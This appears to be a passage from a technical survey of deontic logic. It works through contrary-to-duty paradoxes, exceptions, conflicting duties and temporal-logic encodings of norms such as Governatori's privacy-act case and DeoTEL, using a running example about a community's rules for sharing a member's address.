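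## Duties after a violation, exceptions and conflicting duties

SDL can describe a situation in which Ben breaks norm 2, but it has no good way to add norm 3, which then requires him to tell Ana. Roderick Chisholm discovered this difficulty in 1963 using a story about a man whose neighbours need help. The left column below gives the four sentences of the story as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) report them in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. The right column has the same pattern for Ben, who does not have Ana's consent.

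| Chisholm's man | Ben |
|---|---|
| It ought to be that he goes to help his neighbours. | It ought to be that Ben keeps Ana's address to himself. |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | It ought to be that if Ben keeps it to himself, he does not send Ana a message saying he leaked it. |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | If Ben leaks it, he ought to send the message. |
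| He does not go. | Ben leaks it. |

The first sentence about Ben comes from norm 2, and the third comes from norm 3. The community never adopted the second sentence, but its members would surely accept it, because a false alarm would only frighten Ana. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A good translation should preserve both features.

Let $s$ stand for "Ben leaks the address" and $m$ for "Ben sends the message". The first sentence becomes $O\neg s$ and the last becomes $s$. In each of the two conditional sentences, $O$ can go in front of the whole conditional or only in front of its second half, which makes four combinations. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) shows that all four fail.

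| If he keeps it, no message | If he leaks it, a message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $O(\neg s \rightarrow \neg m)$ | $s \rightarrow Om$ | contradiction |
| $O(\neg s \rightarrow \neg m)$ | $O(s \rightarrow m)$ | the duty to send a message follows from $O\neg s$ |
| $\neg s \rightarrow O\neg m$ | $s \rightarrow Om$ | the duty not to send one follows from $s$ |
| $\neg s \rightarrow O\neg m$ | $O(s \rightarrow m)$ | both conditionals are redundant |

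The top row is the most natural translation, and the contradiction takes three steps:

1. $O\neg s$ and $O(\neg s \rightarrow \neg m)$ give $O\neg m$, by axiom K.
2. $s$ and $s \rightarrow Om$ give $Om$.
3. By axiom D, $O\neg m$ and $Om$ cannot both be true.

The other rows are consistent, but each makes at least one conditional redundant. If Ben keeps the address to himself, $s \rightarrow m$ is true because its "if" part is false. By inheritance, $O\neg s$ therefore entails $O(s \rightarrow m)$. It also entails that it ought to be that if Ben leaks the address, he sells a second copy. Written this way, norm 3 would add nothing to norm 2. Likewise, $\neg s \rightarrow O\neg m$ is true simply because Ben has leaked the address.

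Dropping axiom D does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that Ben would still have a duty to send the message and a duty not to, although nothing in the story suggests a dilemma. SDL without D also combines $O\neg s$ and $Om$ into $O(\neg s \wedge m)$, so Ben ought both to keep the address to himself and to report that he leaked it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

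Pigozzi and van der Torre consider a cleverer translation, which puts a necessity operator in front of both conditionals: $\Box(\neg s \rightarrow O\neg m)$ and $\Box(s \rightarrow Om)$. This makes the four sentences consistent and independent, but the oddity remains. Since Ben has leaked the address, the worlds that count as ideal for him are those in which he kept it secret and yet confesses to leaking it.

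### Ranking worlds from better to worse

In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed ranking all worlds instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. In his logic, $O(q/p)$ means "$q$ is obligatory given $p$", and it is true when $q$ is true in all the best worlds among those where $p$ is true. Logics with such a two-place operator are called dyadic. An unconditional duty $Oq$ holds given any tautology, so it depends on the best worlds overall.

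For Ben, the community might rank the possibilities like this:

1. He keeps the address to himself and sends no message.
2. He keeps it to himself and sends a false alarm.
3. He leaks it and tells Ana.
4. He leaks it and stays silent.

The best world overall has no leak, so $O\neg s$ is true. The best world without a leak has no message, so $O(\neg m/\neg s)$ is true. The best world with a leak has a message, so $O(m/s)$ is true. These sentences are all compatible with Ben's having leaked the address, and no sentence follows from the others. The same method handles the gentle murderer, because the best worlds in which Doe kills his mother are those in which he does it gently. If the community later decides that someone who leaks an address and stays silent must at least ask the recipient to delete it, the community only has to split the bottom rank in two.

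Ben still needs to know what to do now, and for that the logic has to turn a conditional duty into an unconditional one. There are two candidate rules:

- *Factual detachment*: from $p$ and $O(q/p)$, infer $Oq$.
- *Deontic detachment*: from $Op$ and $O(q/p)$, infer $Oq$.

Ben leaked the address, so factual detachment gives him a duty to send the message. He ought to have kept it to himself, so deontic detachment gives him a duty not to send it. No consistent logic with axiom D can have both rules.

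Hansson's semantics validates deontic detachment only. The best worlds overall contain no message, whatever Ben has done. This is a serious drawback, because the duty Ben needs to act on cannot be detached from its conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, the central challenge for such logics is to explain the point of conditional duties that nobody can detach. Loewer and Belzer add that, in their version of the story, "Arabella ought to buy a ticket" is about Arabella's obligations in this world, which may be far from perfect, and not about what happens in perfect worlds.

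Unrestricted factual detachment gives the right result for Ben but a terrible one for Doe. Suppose Doe is going to kill his mother tomorrow, although he could easily refrain. Unrestricted detachment then implies that he has a duty to kill her gently, merely because he will kill her. A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Ben must tell Ana because his leak is settled. Doe can still refrain, so his only duty for now is not to kill his mother.

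Loewer and Belzer attach times to duties for a similar reason. Until Ben leaks the address on Monday at noon, he ought to keep it to himself and send nothing. Afterwards, he ought to send the message. These duties do not conflict because they hold at different times. Attaching times works well for norm 3, but Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot found a version of the puzzle that it does not solve. In their version, there ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs, and if there are dogs, there ought to be signs. There are dogs. A dog and its sign can be there at the same moment, so a change of duties over time does not explain why there ought to be a sign.

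José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two operators instead. *Ideally*, Ben ought to keep the address secret and send nothing, while *actually* he ought to send the message. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not make clear which kind of duty should guide action. Ben cannot fulfil both, and "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here. The entry suggests that the duties differ only in when they are in force, but that reply does not work for the example of the dogs.

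A more recent proposal weakens deontic detachment. From $O\neg s$ and $O(\neg m/\neg s)$, it derives only the combined duty $O(\neg s \wedge \neg m)$, to keep the address secret *and* send nothing. Factual detachment can then add $Om$ without an explicit contradiction, as long as $O\neg m$ does not follow from the combined duty. Inheritance would allow that inference, so the proposal has to reject inheritance, as some critics of Ross's paradox already do.

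### Norms as rules without truth values

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced a different approach, input/output logic, in 2000. A norm in this logic is a pair $(a, x)$, read "if $a$, then $x$ is obligatory". A pair is neither true nor false, so Jørgensen's dilemma does not arise for it.

Let $G$ be a set of norms, $A$ a set of facts, and $Cn$ the function that adds all logical consequences. The simplest version computes the duties as

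$$\mathit{out}_1(G,A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))$$

A program first derives what follows from the facts, then collects the duty from every norm whose condition is among the results, and finally adds whatever follows from those duties. Factual detachment is therefore the basic operation.

Ben's norms are $(\top, \neg s)$, $(\neg s, \neg m)$ and $(s, m)$, where $\top$ is a tautology and marks a norm without a condition. The only fact is $s$. The norms $(\top, \neg s)$ and $(s, m)$ apply, so the output contains $\neg s$ and $m$, which is the pragmatic oddity again. A refined version, constrained input/output logic, removes it by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here that means dropping only $(\top, \neg s)$, since Ben can no longer comply with it. The remaining norms produce $m$, so Ben ought to tell Ana.

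Designers can add other kinds of inference as needed, such as reasoning by cases. Suppose Dev must sweep the hall after a party and also after a meeting, and he knows only that there was one or the other. The simplest version doesn't imply that he must sweep, because neither condition follows from what he knows, but a stronger version with reasoning by cases does. Designers can also add reusable output, which feeds duties back in as if they were facts and so amounts to deontic detachment.

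Makinson showed that reusable output is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A publisher's instructions say that if the text area is 25 by 15 cm, the font size must be 12 points, and that if the font size is 12 points, the references must be in 10 points. An author with a text area of 25 by 15 cm can infer at once that the references must be in 10 points. But suppose that John owes Peter $1,000, and that Peter must write a receipt if John pays. Peter has no duty to write a receipt until John pays. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore define a version in which people may assume that they will fulfil their own duties, but not that others will. This version allows the inference about the references, because the author controls both font sizes, but not the one about the receipt, because the payment depends on John.

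In this treatment of Ben's case, the duty not to leak the address disappears from the output once he leaks it. Logicians call this drawback drowning. A program that checks only current duties would therefore miss the violation. It must also search for norms whose condition is true and whose requirement is false, which is simple because the norms are stored explicitly.

It is harder to combine duties with other statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an obligation in this framework is by definition an output, so it is unclear how to apply "and", "not" or "believes that" to it. "Ana believes that Ben ought to tell her, and he hasn't" is easy to write in a modal logic with an operator for belief, but not here. (The framework normally runs on propositional logic, though other logics can take its place.)

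### Exceptions and conclusions that have to go

In the logics of the earlier sections, norm 4 cannot be an exception to norm 2 because entailment is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Adding the premise that there is an emergency therefore leaves the prohibition in place, and norm 4 contradicts it.

If the exception is written into norm 2, someone must foresee every exception, and a program cannot apply the norm until it has established that there is no emergency. Usually nobody has recorded that fact. People instead apply a rule unless something indicates an exception. A rule is defeasible if its conclusion is withdrawn when an exception is found.

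Hansson's logic looks more promising, because $O(q/p)$ does not entail $O(q/p \wedge r)$. A duty can hold in general and lapse in an emergency. But Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, explains two remaining problems with an example from the philosopher John Horty:

- You ought not to eat with your fingers.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
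- If there is asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

A sensible guest who is served asparagus will still use a napkin but will ignore the general rule against eating with fingers. Hansson's logic permits this exception, but it does not carry the napkin rule over to meals with asparagus. It treats every new circumstance as a possible exception, so its general duties give little guidance in particular cases. Without the asparagus rule, the guest should conclude that eating with fingers is forbidden for asparagus too. Adding the rule has to remove this conclusion, but under monotonic entailment, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

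The other problem is that Hansson's logic makes the exceptional case itself forbidden. Suppose one of the best worlds overall contained asparagus. It would then be one of the best worlds with asparagus, so people there would eat with their fingers. But nobody eats with their fingers in any of the best worlds overall. So none of those worlds contains asparagus, which means that there ought to be no asparagus. A version of norm 4 that *required* sharing in emergencies would likewise imply that there ought to be no emergencies. That conclusion sounds true only because emergencies are bad for other reasons.

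Horty's own solution, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), uses default logic, which adds defeasible rules to ordinary logic. He treats norms as default rules with priorities. When the conditions of two conflicting rules both hold, the rule with higher priority defeats the other, and the guest's duties are what follows from the remaining rules. If the rule about asparagus has priority over the rule about fingers, the logic does not derive "no fingers" but still derives "napkin".

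Norm 4 is only a permission, and defeasible deontic logic, developed by Guido Governatori and colleagues, suits it better. It has strict rules without exceptions, defeasible rules, and *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. A ranking of the rules settles conflicts between them. If norm 2 is a defeasible rule and norm 4 is a defeater, an emergency blocks the conclusion that Ben must not share Ana's address, without creating a duty to share it. Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights could block that conclusion only by turning the permission into a duty.

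Governatori and Antonino Rotolo also added a way to chain a duty to its remedy, as in "do not share the address, and failing that, tell Ana". The remedy becomes a duty only if the original duty was in force and Ben violated it. In an emergency the original duty is not in force, so Ben does not have to tell Ana. The English wording of norm 3 doesn't settle whether he should tell her anyway, and a community that wants him to can write norm 3 as a separate rule that applies to every disclosure without consent.

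Defeasible reasoning of this kind can be very fast. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory without deontic operators in time proportional to the theory's size.

The 2025 paper *A logic for default deontic reasoning* instead attaches exceptions to the rules of proof. Each rule lists what the facts must entail and what they must not entail for the rule to apply. In one example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing verses of the Torah) unless it is night. The logic derives a praying man's duty unless the facts entail that it is night. Norm 2 could list "emergency" as an exception in the same way. Nobody would need to prove that there was no emergency, but someone would still have to add each new exception to the list.

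### Telling an exception from a violation

Prakken and Sergot devised a set of rules for holiday cottages that combines an exception with a duty that applies after a violation: there ought to be no fence; if there is a fence, it ought to be white; and if the cottage is near a cliff, there ought to be a fence. A white fence near a cliff breaks no rule. Anywhere else it still breaks the first rule, but it is better than a fence of another color. The second and third rules are both conditional and both require something that involves a fence, so a logic that simply lets specific rules override general ones could wrongly treat the second rule as permission to build a white fence.

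Parent uses a test to separate the two. A specific norm overrides a general one only if three conditions hold:

1. Nobody can do what both norms require.
2. The specific norm's condition entails the general norm's condition, but not the other way round.
3. Someone could still obey the general norm while the specific norm's condition holds.

In the gentle murderer example, the specific norm applies if Doe kills. He cannot kill and also obey "do not kill", so the third condition fails and the prohibition stands. A cottage near a cliff can have no fence, so the cliff creates a real exception. By the same test, Ben's leak does not cancel norm 2, but an emergency could, because he can keep an address secret during one.

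Parent then ranks worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. One world is at least as good as another if every duty violated in it is also violated in the other, ignoring overridden duties. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then as good as eating soup with a spoon. The normality ranking is based on statements that the designer supplies, such as "normally there is no asparagus". Parent evaluates a duty by comparing only the most normal worlds in which the person does what it requires with the most normal worlds in which they do not.

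This handles all the problem cases. The logic implies that the napkin rule still applies when asparagus is served, and it blocks the rule against eating with fingers in that case. It does not imply that there ought to be no asparagus, because a normal world with asparagus can be just as good as one without. The general rule against eating with fingers still holds, since most meals are normal.

The designer has to specify what is normal as well as what is right. Parent leaves permissions that act as exceptions for future work, along with priorities between duties, so the system can treat norm 4 as an exception only if the community rewrites it as a duty.

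Reasoning may also be slow. Parent connects a simpler version of the system, without the normality ranking, to constrained input/output logic. This places the problem of deciding whether a duty follows in the complexity class $\Pi_2^p$. Roughly, a program may have to go through exponentially many sets of compatible norms and solve a propositional entailment problem for each one. Computer scientists expect the hardest problems in this class to be harder than NP-complete problems.

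### When both duties stand

Sometimes neither of two conflicting norms is an exception to the other. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention that US anti-terrorism law required the money-transfer company SWIFT to disclose customer information, but European law forbade the disclosure. Similarly, suppose Carla has promised Ana to come to a meeting and promised Dev to stay away. Let $g$ stand for "Carla goes". Her promises give $Og$ and $O\neg g$, which contradict axiom D, so SDL has no model of her situation.

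Some philosophers think this is correct. Norms exist to direct behaviour, they argue, and two norms that nobody can obey together cannot direct anyone, so one of them cannot be a real duty. Even if they are right about morality, SWIFT's lawyers still had two laws to deal with, and a program that checks compliance needs to represent both.

Giving up D is not enough, because SDL's other principles produce what logicians call deontic explosion:

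1. Carla's duties $Og$ and $O\neg g$ combine into $O(g \wedge \neg g)$.
2. A contradiction entails every formula.
3. By inheritance, $Oq$ for any $q$ at all.

This derivation would oblige Carla to burn down the hall because of one broken promise, so a logic that tolerates dilemmas has to block it somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to do this. A useful test is whether a program can still derive that Dev ought to return the borrowed chairs, given that he must return them or pay for them and is forbidden to pay. Carla's promises have nothing to do with Dev's chairs, so they should not affect the answer.

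| Kind of logic | What it gives up | Dev's duty to return the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggregative | combining two duties into one | lost, because the derivation has to combine his duties |
| Inheritance-free | deriving duties from the consequences of a duty | only the combined duty to return them and not pay |
| Paraconsistent | the rule that a contradiction entails everything | usually lost, because most such logics also reject the step from "A or B" and "not B" to "A" |
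| Adaptive | one of the above, but only for duties that conflict | kept |

Lou Goble's systems restrict inheritance instead of abolishing it. In them, Dev can infer the separate duty to return the chairs if a further premise states that returning them without paying is permitted. Adaptive logics don't need this premise. They apply all of SDL's principles by default and suspend one only where the premises reveal a conflict, so they are non-monotonic.

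Constrained input/output logic gives a similar result by a different method. Suppose Ben could save either of two drowning twins but not both. There are two largest sets of norms he can obey, one for each twin. If a duty is whatever *at least one* of these sets requires, Ben ought to save the first twin and ought to save the second, but the logic does not combine these into a duty to save both. If a duty is whatever *every* such set requires, he has no duty to save either twin in particular, but he ought to save one or the other. Ben can use the second reading as advice, and the first is useful for recording the duty he will fail to meet whichever twin he saves.

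It is better to find such conflicts before someone faces them. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss how to define a coherent set of norms and find that obvious definitions fail. One way to test a rulebook for coherence is to suppose that the condition of one norm is true and check whether the resulting duties are consistent. This works better than requiring the rulebook's output to be consistent with the facts, because then every violation would make the rulebook incoherent, and Adam's fall would show that something was wrong with God's commands.

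Even this test can miss a conflict. Suppose one norm forbids sharing without consent and another requires sharing in an emergency. Each condition alone creates one duty, and the duties conflict only when both conditions hold. The program therefore has to allow for every consistent combination of conditions.

### Prima facie duties and moral particularism

W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter paradox) thought that people in Carla's position have conflicting *prima facie* duties. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise, is what one ought to do unless a weightier duty opposes it. Only the duty that prevails after weighing them all is one's duty all things considered. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from E. J. Lemmon, someone has agreed to meet a friend for lunch, but then their own child starts to choke. The duty to take the child to hospital clearly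 overrides the duty to meet the friend.

On this view, SDL can be a logic of duties all things considered, which never conflict, but it cannot derive them from prima facie duties. Horty's defaults can, using priorities in place of weights. Constrained input/output logic can too, if a priority ordering selects the best of the largest sets of norms that a person can obey together. But the ordering may not settle every conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the resistance against the German occupation, and it is far from clear that either duty ranks higher or that they are equal.

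Ross also observed that a person can still owe something after a duty has been outweighed. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to prevent a disaster should still make it up to the person they promised. This suggests another answer to the question of whether Ben owes Ana a message after giving her address to the ambulance crew. He may owe her an explanation if the emergency *outweighs* his duty of confidentiality, but he owes her nothing if it *cancels* the duty. Defeasible logics can represent either, but a program's rules must specify which one the community meant.

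Jonathan Dancy goes further than Ross and denies that morality depends on general principles, a position called particularism. For Ross, a promise always gives you a reason to keep it, even when other reasons outweigh that one. Dancy thinks a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to them. But Dancy argues that if you discover they stole it from the library, you have no reason to return it to them, not even a weak one. If every feature can change its force like this, it seems that no exceptionless rule can link features of acts to what people ought to do.

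Horty replies that reasons can change their force even when general rules govern them. His default logic includes rules that cancel other rules. One default might be that if you borrowed something, you should return it to the lender, and another that the first does not apply if the lender stole it. When the book is stolen, the first default is cancelled rather than outweighed by a stronger reason, so the borrowing is no longer a reason for anything, as Dancy claims. The same two rules still cover both the case where the book is stolen and the case where it isn't.

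This reply defeats the argument that there are no principles because reasons change. The rules still have exceptions, and the reply does not prove that a finite list of rules is enough. For example, if the library has since given the lender the book, the rule about stolen goods needs its own exception, and a particularist expects such additions never to end.

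## Temporal logic and the dispute over whether it can state norms

The defeasible logics in the last section can derive that Ben must tell Ana about the leak, but most leave out the deadline. Temporal logic builds time into its models. A formula is true or false of a *run*, a sequence of states that a system passes through.

Amir Pnueli introduced the best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 to reason about programs. It adds four operators to propositional logic:

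| Formula | Read as | True at a moment when |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | next φ | φ is true at the next moment |
| $\Diamond\varphi$ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later moment |
| $\Box\varphi$ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later moment |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | φ until ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that |

Many authors write $F$ and $G$ for ◇ and □, but this $F$ is easy to confuse with the $F$ of "forbidden". A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first moment, and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do.

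To write norm 3, let each moment last an hour. Let $s$ stand for "Ben passes on Ana's address", $c$ for "Ana has consented" and $m$ for "Ben tells Ana". The norm becomes

$$\Box\big((s \wedge \neg c) \rightarrow (m \vee Xm \vee XXm \vee \dots \vee X^{24}m)\big)$$

where $X^{24}$ is short for 24 nexts in a row. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as speed, has a shorter notation, $\Diamond_{[0,24]}m$, for "$m$ within 24 hours".

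Without the deadline, the right-hand side would be $\Diamond m$, and no finite record could show that Ben had broken the norm, because he might still tell Ana later. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the standard distinction between safety properties, which rule out something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen. The deadline turns norm 3 from a liveness property into a safety property, so a program can report a breach as soon as the day is over.

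Norm 2 has a shorter formula, $\Box(s \rightarrow c)$. LTL cannot express norm 1, which compares two counts that have no upper limit, because a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check any LTL formula but cannot make that comparison. As in propositional logic, each pair of members needs its own copy of norms 2 and 3.

### Duties to meet once and duties to keep up

Ben fulfils norm 3 once he has told Ana, whereas norm 2 requires him to protect her address at every moment. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, calls a duty like norm 3 an *achievement* obligation and one like norm 2 a *maintenance* obligation. The difference affects any score that counts violations, because Ben can break norm 2 every hour of the week but can miss the deadline for a particular message only once.

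Some deontic logics have an operator for deadlines. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes one, written $O(\rho \leq \delta)$, which means that ρ must become true no later than δ. Software that checks whether a company's procedures comply with regulations often uses the temporal operators themselves to represent duties. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) criticises two such tools, MoBuCom and Compass, for mostly checking only the order of tasks. They do not represent violations, ways of making up for them, or different types of obligation.

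Writing maintenance obligations with □ and achievement obligations with ◇ leaves no symbol for permission. In SDL, "permitted" means "not obligatory that not". If "obligatory" is □, then "permitted" is ¬□¬, which is equivalent to ◇. The formula $\Diamond s$ would then have to mean that Ben may share the address, although it actually means that he will.

### A run that satisfies the formulas and breaks the act

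Governatori built a test case around this problem. It is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. Someone who has collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

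An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it gives the organisation a defence for having collected it. But the organisation was never *permitted* to collect the personal information, so by section 3 it broke the law when it collected the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

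His translation uses □¬ for prohibition and ◇ for permission. He also adds an operator ⊗ for duties that someone can make up for: φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ is always true, or if φ is false at some moment and ψ is true then or later. The act becomes

- N1: ¬*order* → (¬*personal* ⊗ *destroy*)
- N2: *order* → ◇*personal*
- N3: □¬*personal* → □¬*medical*
- N4: ◇*personal* → ◇*medical*

The organisation's run satisfies all four. N1 is true because the destruction follows the illegal collection, and N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is meant to prohibit the collection of medical information whenever the collection of personal information is prohibited. But its "if" part is false because the organisation did collect personal information, so N3 does not prohibit collecting medical information. In effect, illegally collecting personal information counts as permission to collect it, and that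 permission extends to medical information. Governatori concludes that LTL might not be suitable for norms.

The translation also treats conduct that the act excuses as a violation. If the organisation had collected only personal information and destroyed it unread, the act would excuse it, but N4 would be false because the organisation never collected any medical information. N3 and N4 together make ◇*personal* and ◇*medical* equivalent. Governatori notices this and calls it a harmless side-effect, but it means that the organisation that broke the act satisfies the formulas and the one that the act excuses does not.

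### Sorting runs into three classes

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the problem is the translation. "Permitted" and "will eventually happen" have completely different meanings, so nobody should expect ◇ to express permission. They describe instead which runs keep the act and which break it. With one redundant part left out, their formulas are:

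- *Compliant:* □(*order* ∨ (¬*personal* ∧ ¬*medical*))
- *Weakly compliant:* ◇(¬*order* ∧ *personal*) ∧ □((¬*order* ∧ *personal*) → ◇*destroy*) ∧ □(¬*order* → ¬*medical*)
- *Violating:* ◇(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*personal* ∧ ¬◇*destroy*)))

Alechina and colleagues state that every run falls into exactly one class, which follows easily from the formulas. A run is not violating if nobody ever collects medical information without an order and destruction follows every collection of personal information without an order. The formula for weak compliance combines these two conditions with a third, that at least one unauthorised collection of personal information took place. If none took place, the condition about destruction holds trivially, and what remains is the formula for full compliance. Every non-violating run is therefore either fully compliant or weakly compliant, but not both.

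| Run | Under the act | N1–N4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order; collects both, then destroys the personal information | broken | satisfied | violating |
| No order; collects only personal information, then destroys it | excused | not satisfied | weakly compliant |
| Has an order; collects nothing | kept | not satisfied | compliant |

The formulas have a loophole, because destroying one file excuses every earlier illegal collection. An organisation could collect personal information illegally every day for a year, destroy one file on the last day, and still be weakly compliant. Using a separate atom for each file would close the loophole without requiring a stronger logic. Alechina and colleagues suggest other refinements that the same logic can express, such as a time limit and a formula stating that nobody reads the data until someone has destroyed it.

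### What the reply leaves open

The three formulas refute the claim that LTL must misjudge the organisation's run. Governatori had already conceded that only one particular translation fails, and that the paradox also arises in SDL. If a state with a compensated violation is legal, and "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", then the violation counts as permitted. This suggests that the problem comes from the definition of permission, which has little to do with time.

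He had also anticipated this kind of reply. Someone could list all the runs that comply with the act and derive formulas from the list, but he calls that useless. Part of his reason is that a system will always pass a check against formulas derived from its own runs, so the check reveals nothing. That does not apply to the three formulas, which Alechina and colleagues derived from the act. A program can check them against any system and may well find a violation.

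His other reason, that people have to work out which norms apply before anyone can write the formulas, is stronger. Section 3 makes one prohibition depend on a permission. Alechina and colleagues replaced "permitted to collect personal information" with *order* because they could see that a court order was the only source of permission. They did not derive this in LTL, which has no formula for the permission. A program outside the logic could test for permission by searching for a non-violating run that includes the collection. But the result would not be a formula, so no norm written in LTL could depend on it.

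This also makes the LTL version of the act harder to amend. Suppose parliament adds that anyone permitted to collect medical information may also collect dental records. A logic with a permission operator can derive that a court order now covers dental records, but with LTL a person must trace the chain back to *order* and write the result into the formulas. If parliament also lets people authorise the collection of their own data, the act needs only one new clause, but someone has to edit all five occurrences of *order* in the three formulas.

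In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan keep norms separate from the description of the system. Each norm has a condition that triggers it, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline that ends it, and a sanction. A designer can then add a set of norms to a system and check what its agents can still bring about.

In a later talk abstract on ACSW's conference page *Professor Guido Governatori*, Governatori still argues that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the law. The three formulas avoid the conflict with the law only by leaving out permission.

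### Operators for duty and time together

Recent work mostly avoids this choice by using separate operators for duty and for time. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines LTL's operators with $O$, $F$ and $P$ in a logic called DeoTEL, which also allows exceptions. DeoTEL has two negations. The formula ∼φ means there is explicit evidence against φ, while ¬φ means only that there is no evidence for φ. The formula $Ps$ is short for $\sim\!Fs$, so permission to share means there is explicit evidence that sharing is not forbidden.

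With $e$ for a medical emergency and $d$ for the end of Ben's day, three of the test norms become:

- Norm 2: □((¬$c$ ∧ ¬$Ps$) → $Fs$)
- Norm 3: □(($Fs$ ∧ $s$) → $A_d(m)$)
- Norm 4: □($e$ → $Ps$)

If Ben gives Ana's address to a salesman, nothing permits it, so the prohibition $Fs$ holds and he has violated it. This triggers $A_d(m)$, the duty to tell Ana by the deadline. If he gives it to an ambulance crew in an emergency, norm 4 permits it, so norm 2 no longer yields a prohibition and norm 3 is not triggered. Norm 4 remains a permission throughout, which neither Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights nor Parent's ranking of worlds allowed.

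Soldà and colleagues handle the deadline with a repeater, an atom that carries over from each moment to the next until a stopping condition is met or another rule cancels it. For a maintenance obligation, the repeater produces a new duty at every moment, so someone can violate the obligation repeatedly. For an achievement obligation such as $A_d(m)$, it produces the duty $Om$ only once, when Ben tells Ana or when the deadline arrives. Violations can therefore be counted. If the duty were instead "it is obligatory that Ben tells Ana by Tuesday", inheritance would inflate the count, as it did for Ross's letter, by adding duties to tell her by Wednesday, by Thursday and so on. However, $Om$ is not yet true on Monday evening, so a program for reminding Ben has to check for the repeater instead.

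Soldà and colleagues test DeoTEL on pandemic rules. Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must also report their quarantine before the negative test. While they are breaking quarantine, they must not report that they are in it. Someone who puts off the report until the last moment and has left quarantine by then is both required and forbidden to report. SDL has no model of this situation. DeoTEL accepts it if the facts specify whether the person reports, because one of the two duties has then been violated.

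Like Engesser and Ciabattoni's fragment, the logic cannot express an obligation that lets Dev choose between returning the chairs and paying for them, because $O(\mathit{return} \vee \mathit{pay})$ is equivalent to $O\,\mathit{return} \vee O\,\mathit{pay}$.

Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder than the corresponding PSPACE-complete problem for LTL. But Soldà and colleagues identify a fragment that covers all their examples and that a program can translate into LTL without making the formulas much larger. In the translation, $Fs$ and $Ps$ become ordinary atoms, and the program works out what follows from the exceptions. This resolves much of the dispute. Governatori was right that "always" and "eventually" cannot also serve as duty and permission, but LTL can represent duty and permission with separate atoms. People can add or amend norms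 in DeoTEL and let a program redo the translation.

*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) focuses on how duties arise. It uses the situation calculus, a first-order language for describing how actions change the world. Obligation works as in SDL, with situations in place of worlds, but actions can change which situations count as ideal. For example, once Carla promises Ana that she will come to the meeting, only situations in which Carla comes would count as ideal.

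Adding deontic operators does not help if the program discards them before it checks anything. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, wrote rules for a system that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data. One rule covers withdrawal of consent:

$$O\big(\mathit{Withdraw}(S,p,t) \rightarrow \Box_{t'>t}\,\neg\mathit{ConsentValid}(p,t')\big)$$

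If system $S$ records at time $t$ that participant $p$ has withdrawn, $p$'s consent must be invalid at every later time. Taken literally, this rule means $p$ can never rejoin the study.

Adedeji and colleagues gave the rules to Z3, a program that searches for models, which found the rules consistent. But in the model it produced, the system collected no data, used none and recorded no withdrawals. This satisfies rules about data just as a community where nobody shares anything satisfies norm 2. They recognised this and also tested specific scenarios. Z3 found that data collection was possible when all the requirements were met, and that every scenario with a violation was impossible.

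The second result was inevitable because the program had turned the obligations into constraints that always hold, so each violation contradicted one of them. A system that has already collected data without consent therefore has no model, the rules cannot specify what it should do next, and Norm 3 would be useless in this form.

### Equal treatment compares two runs

Suppose the community wants its app to treat members of all ages equally. If an old and a young member made similar requests last month, an ordinary formula can compare the two cases within a single record. But if Ana asks whether she would have got the same answer if she had been thirty years younger, she is comparing the actual run with one that never happened.

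No formula about single runs can state this kind of equality, in LTL or any other language. Take two runs that start with equally urgent requests:

- In run $x$, a young member asks for help and the app finds a volunteer.
- In run $y$, an old member asks for help and the app does not.

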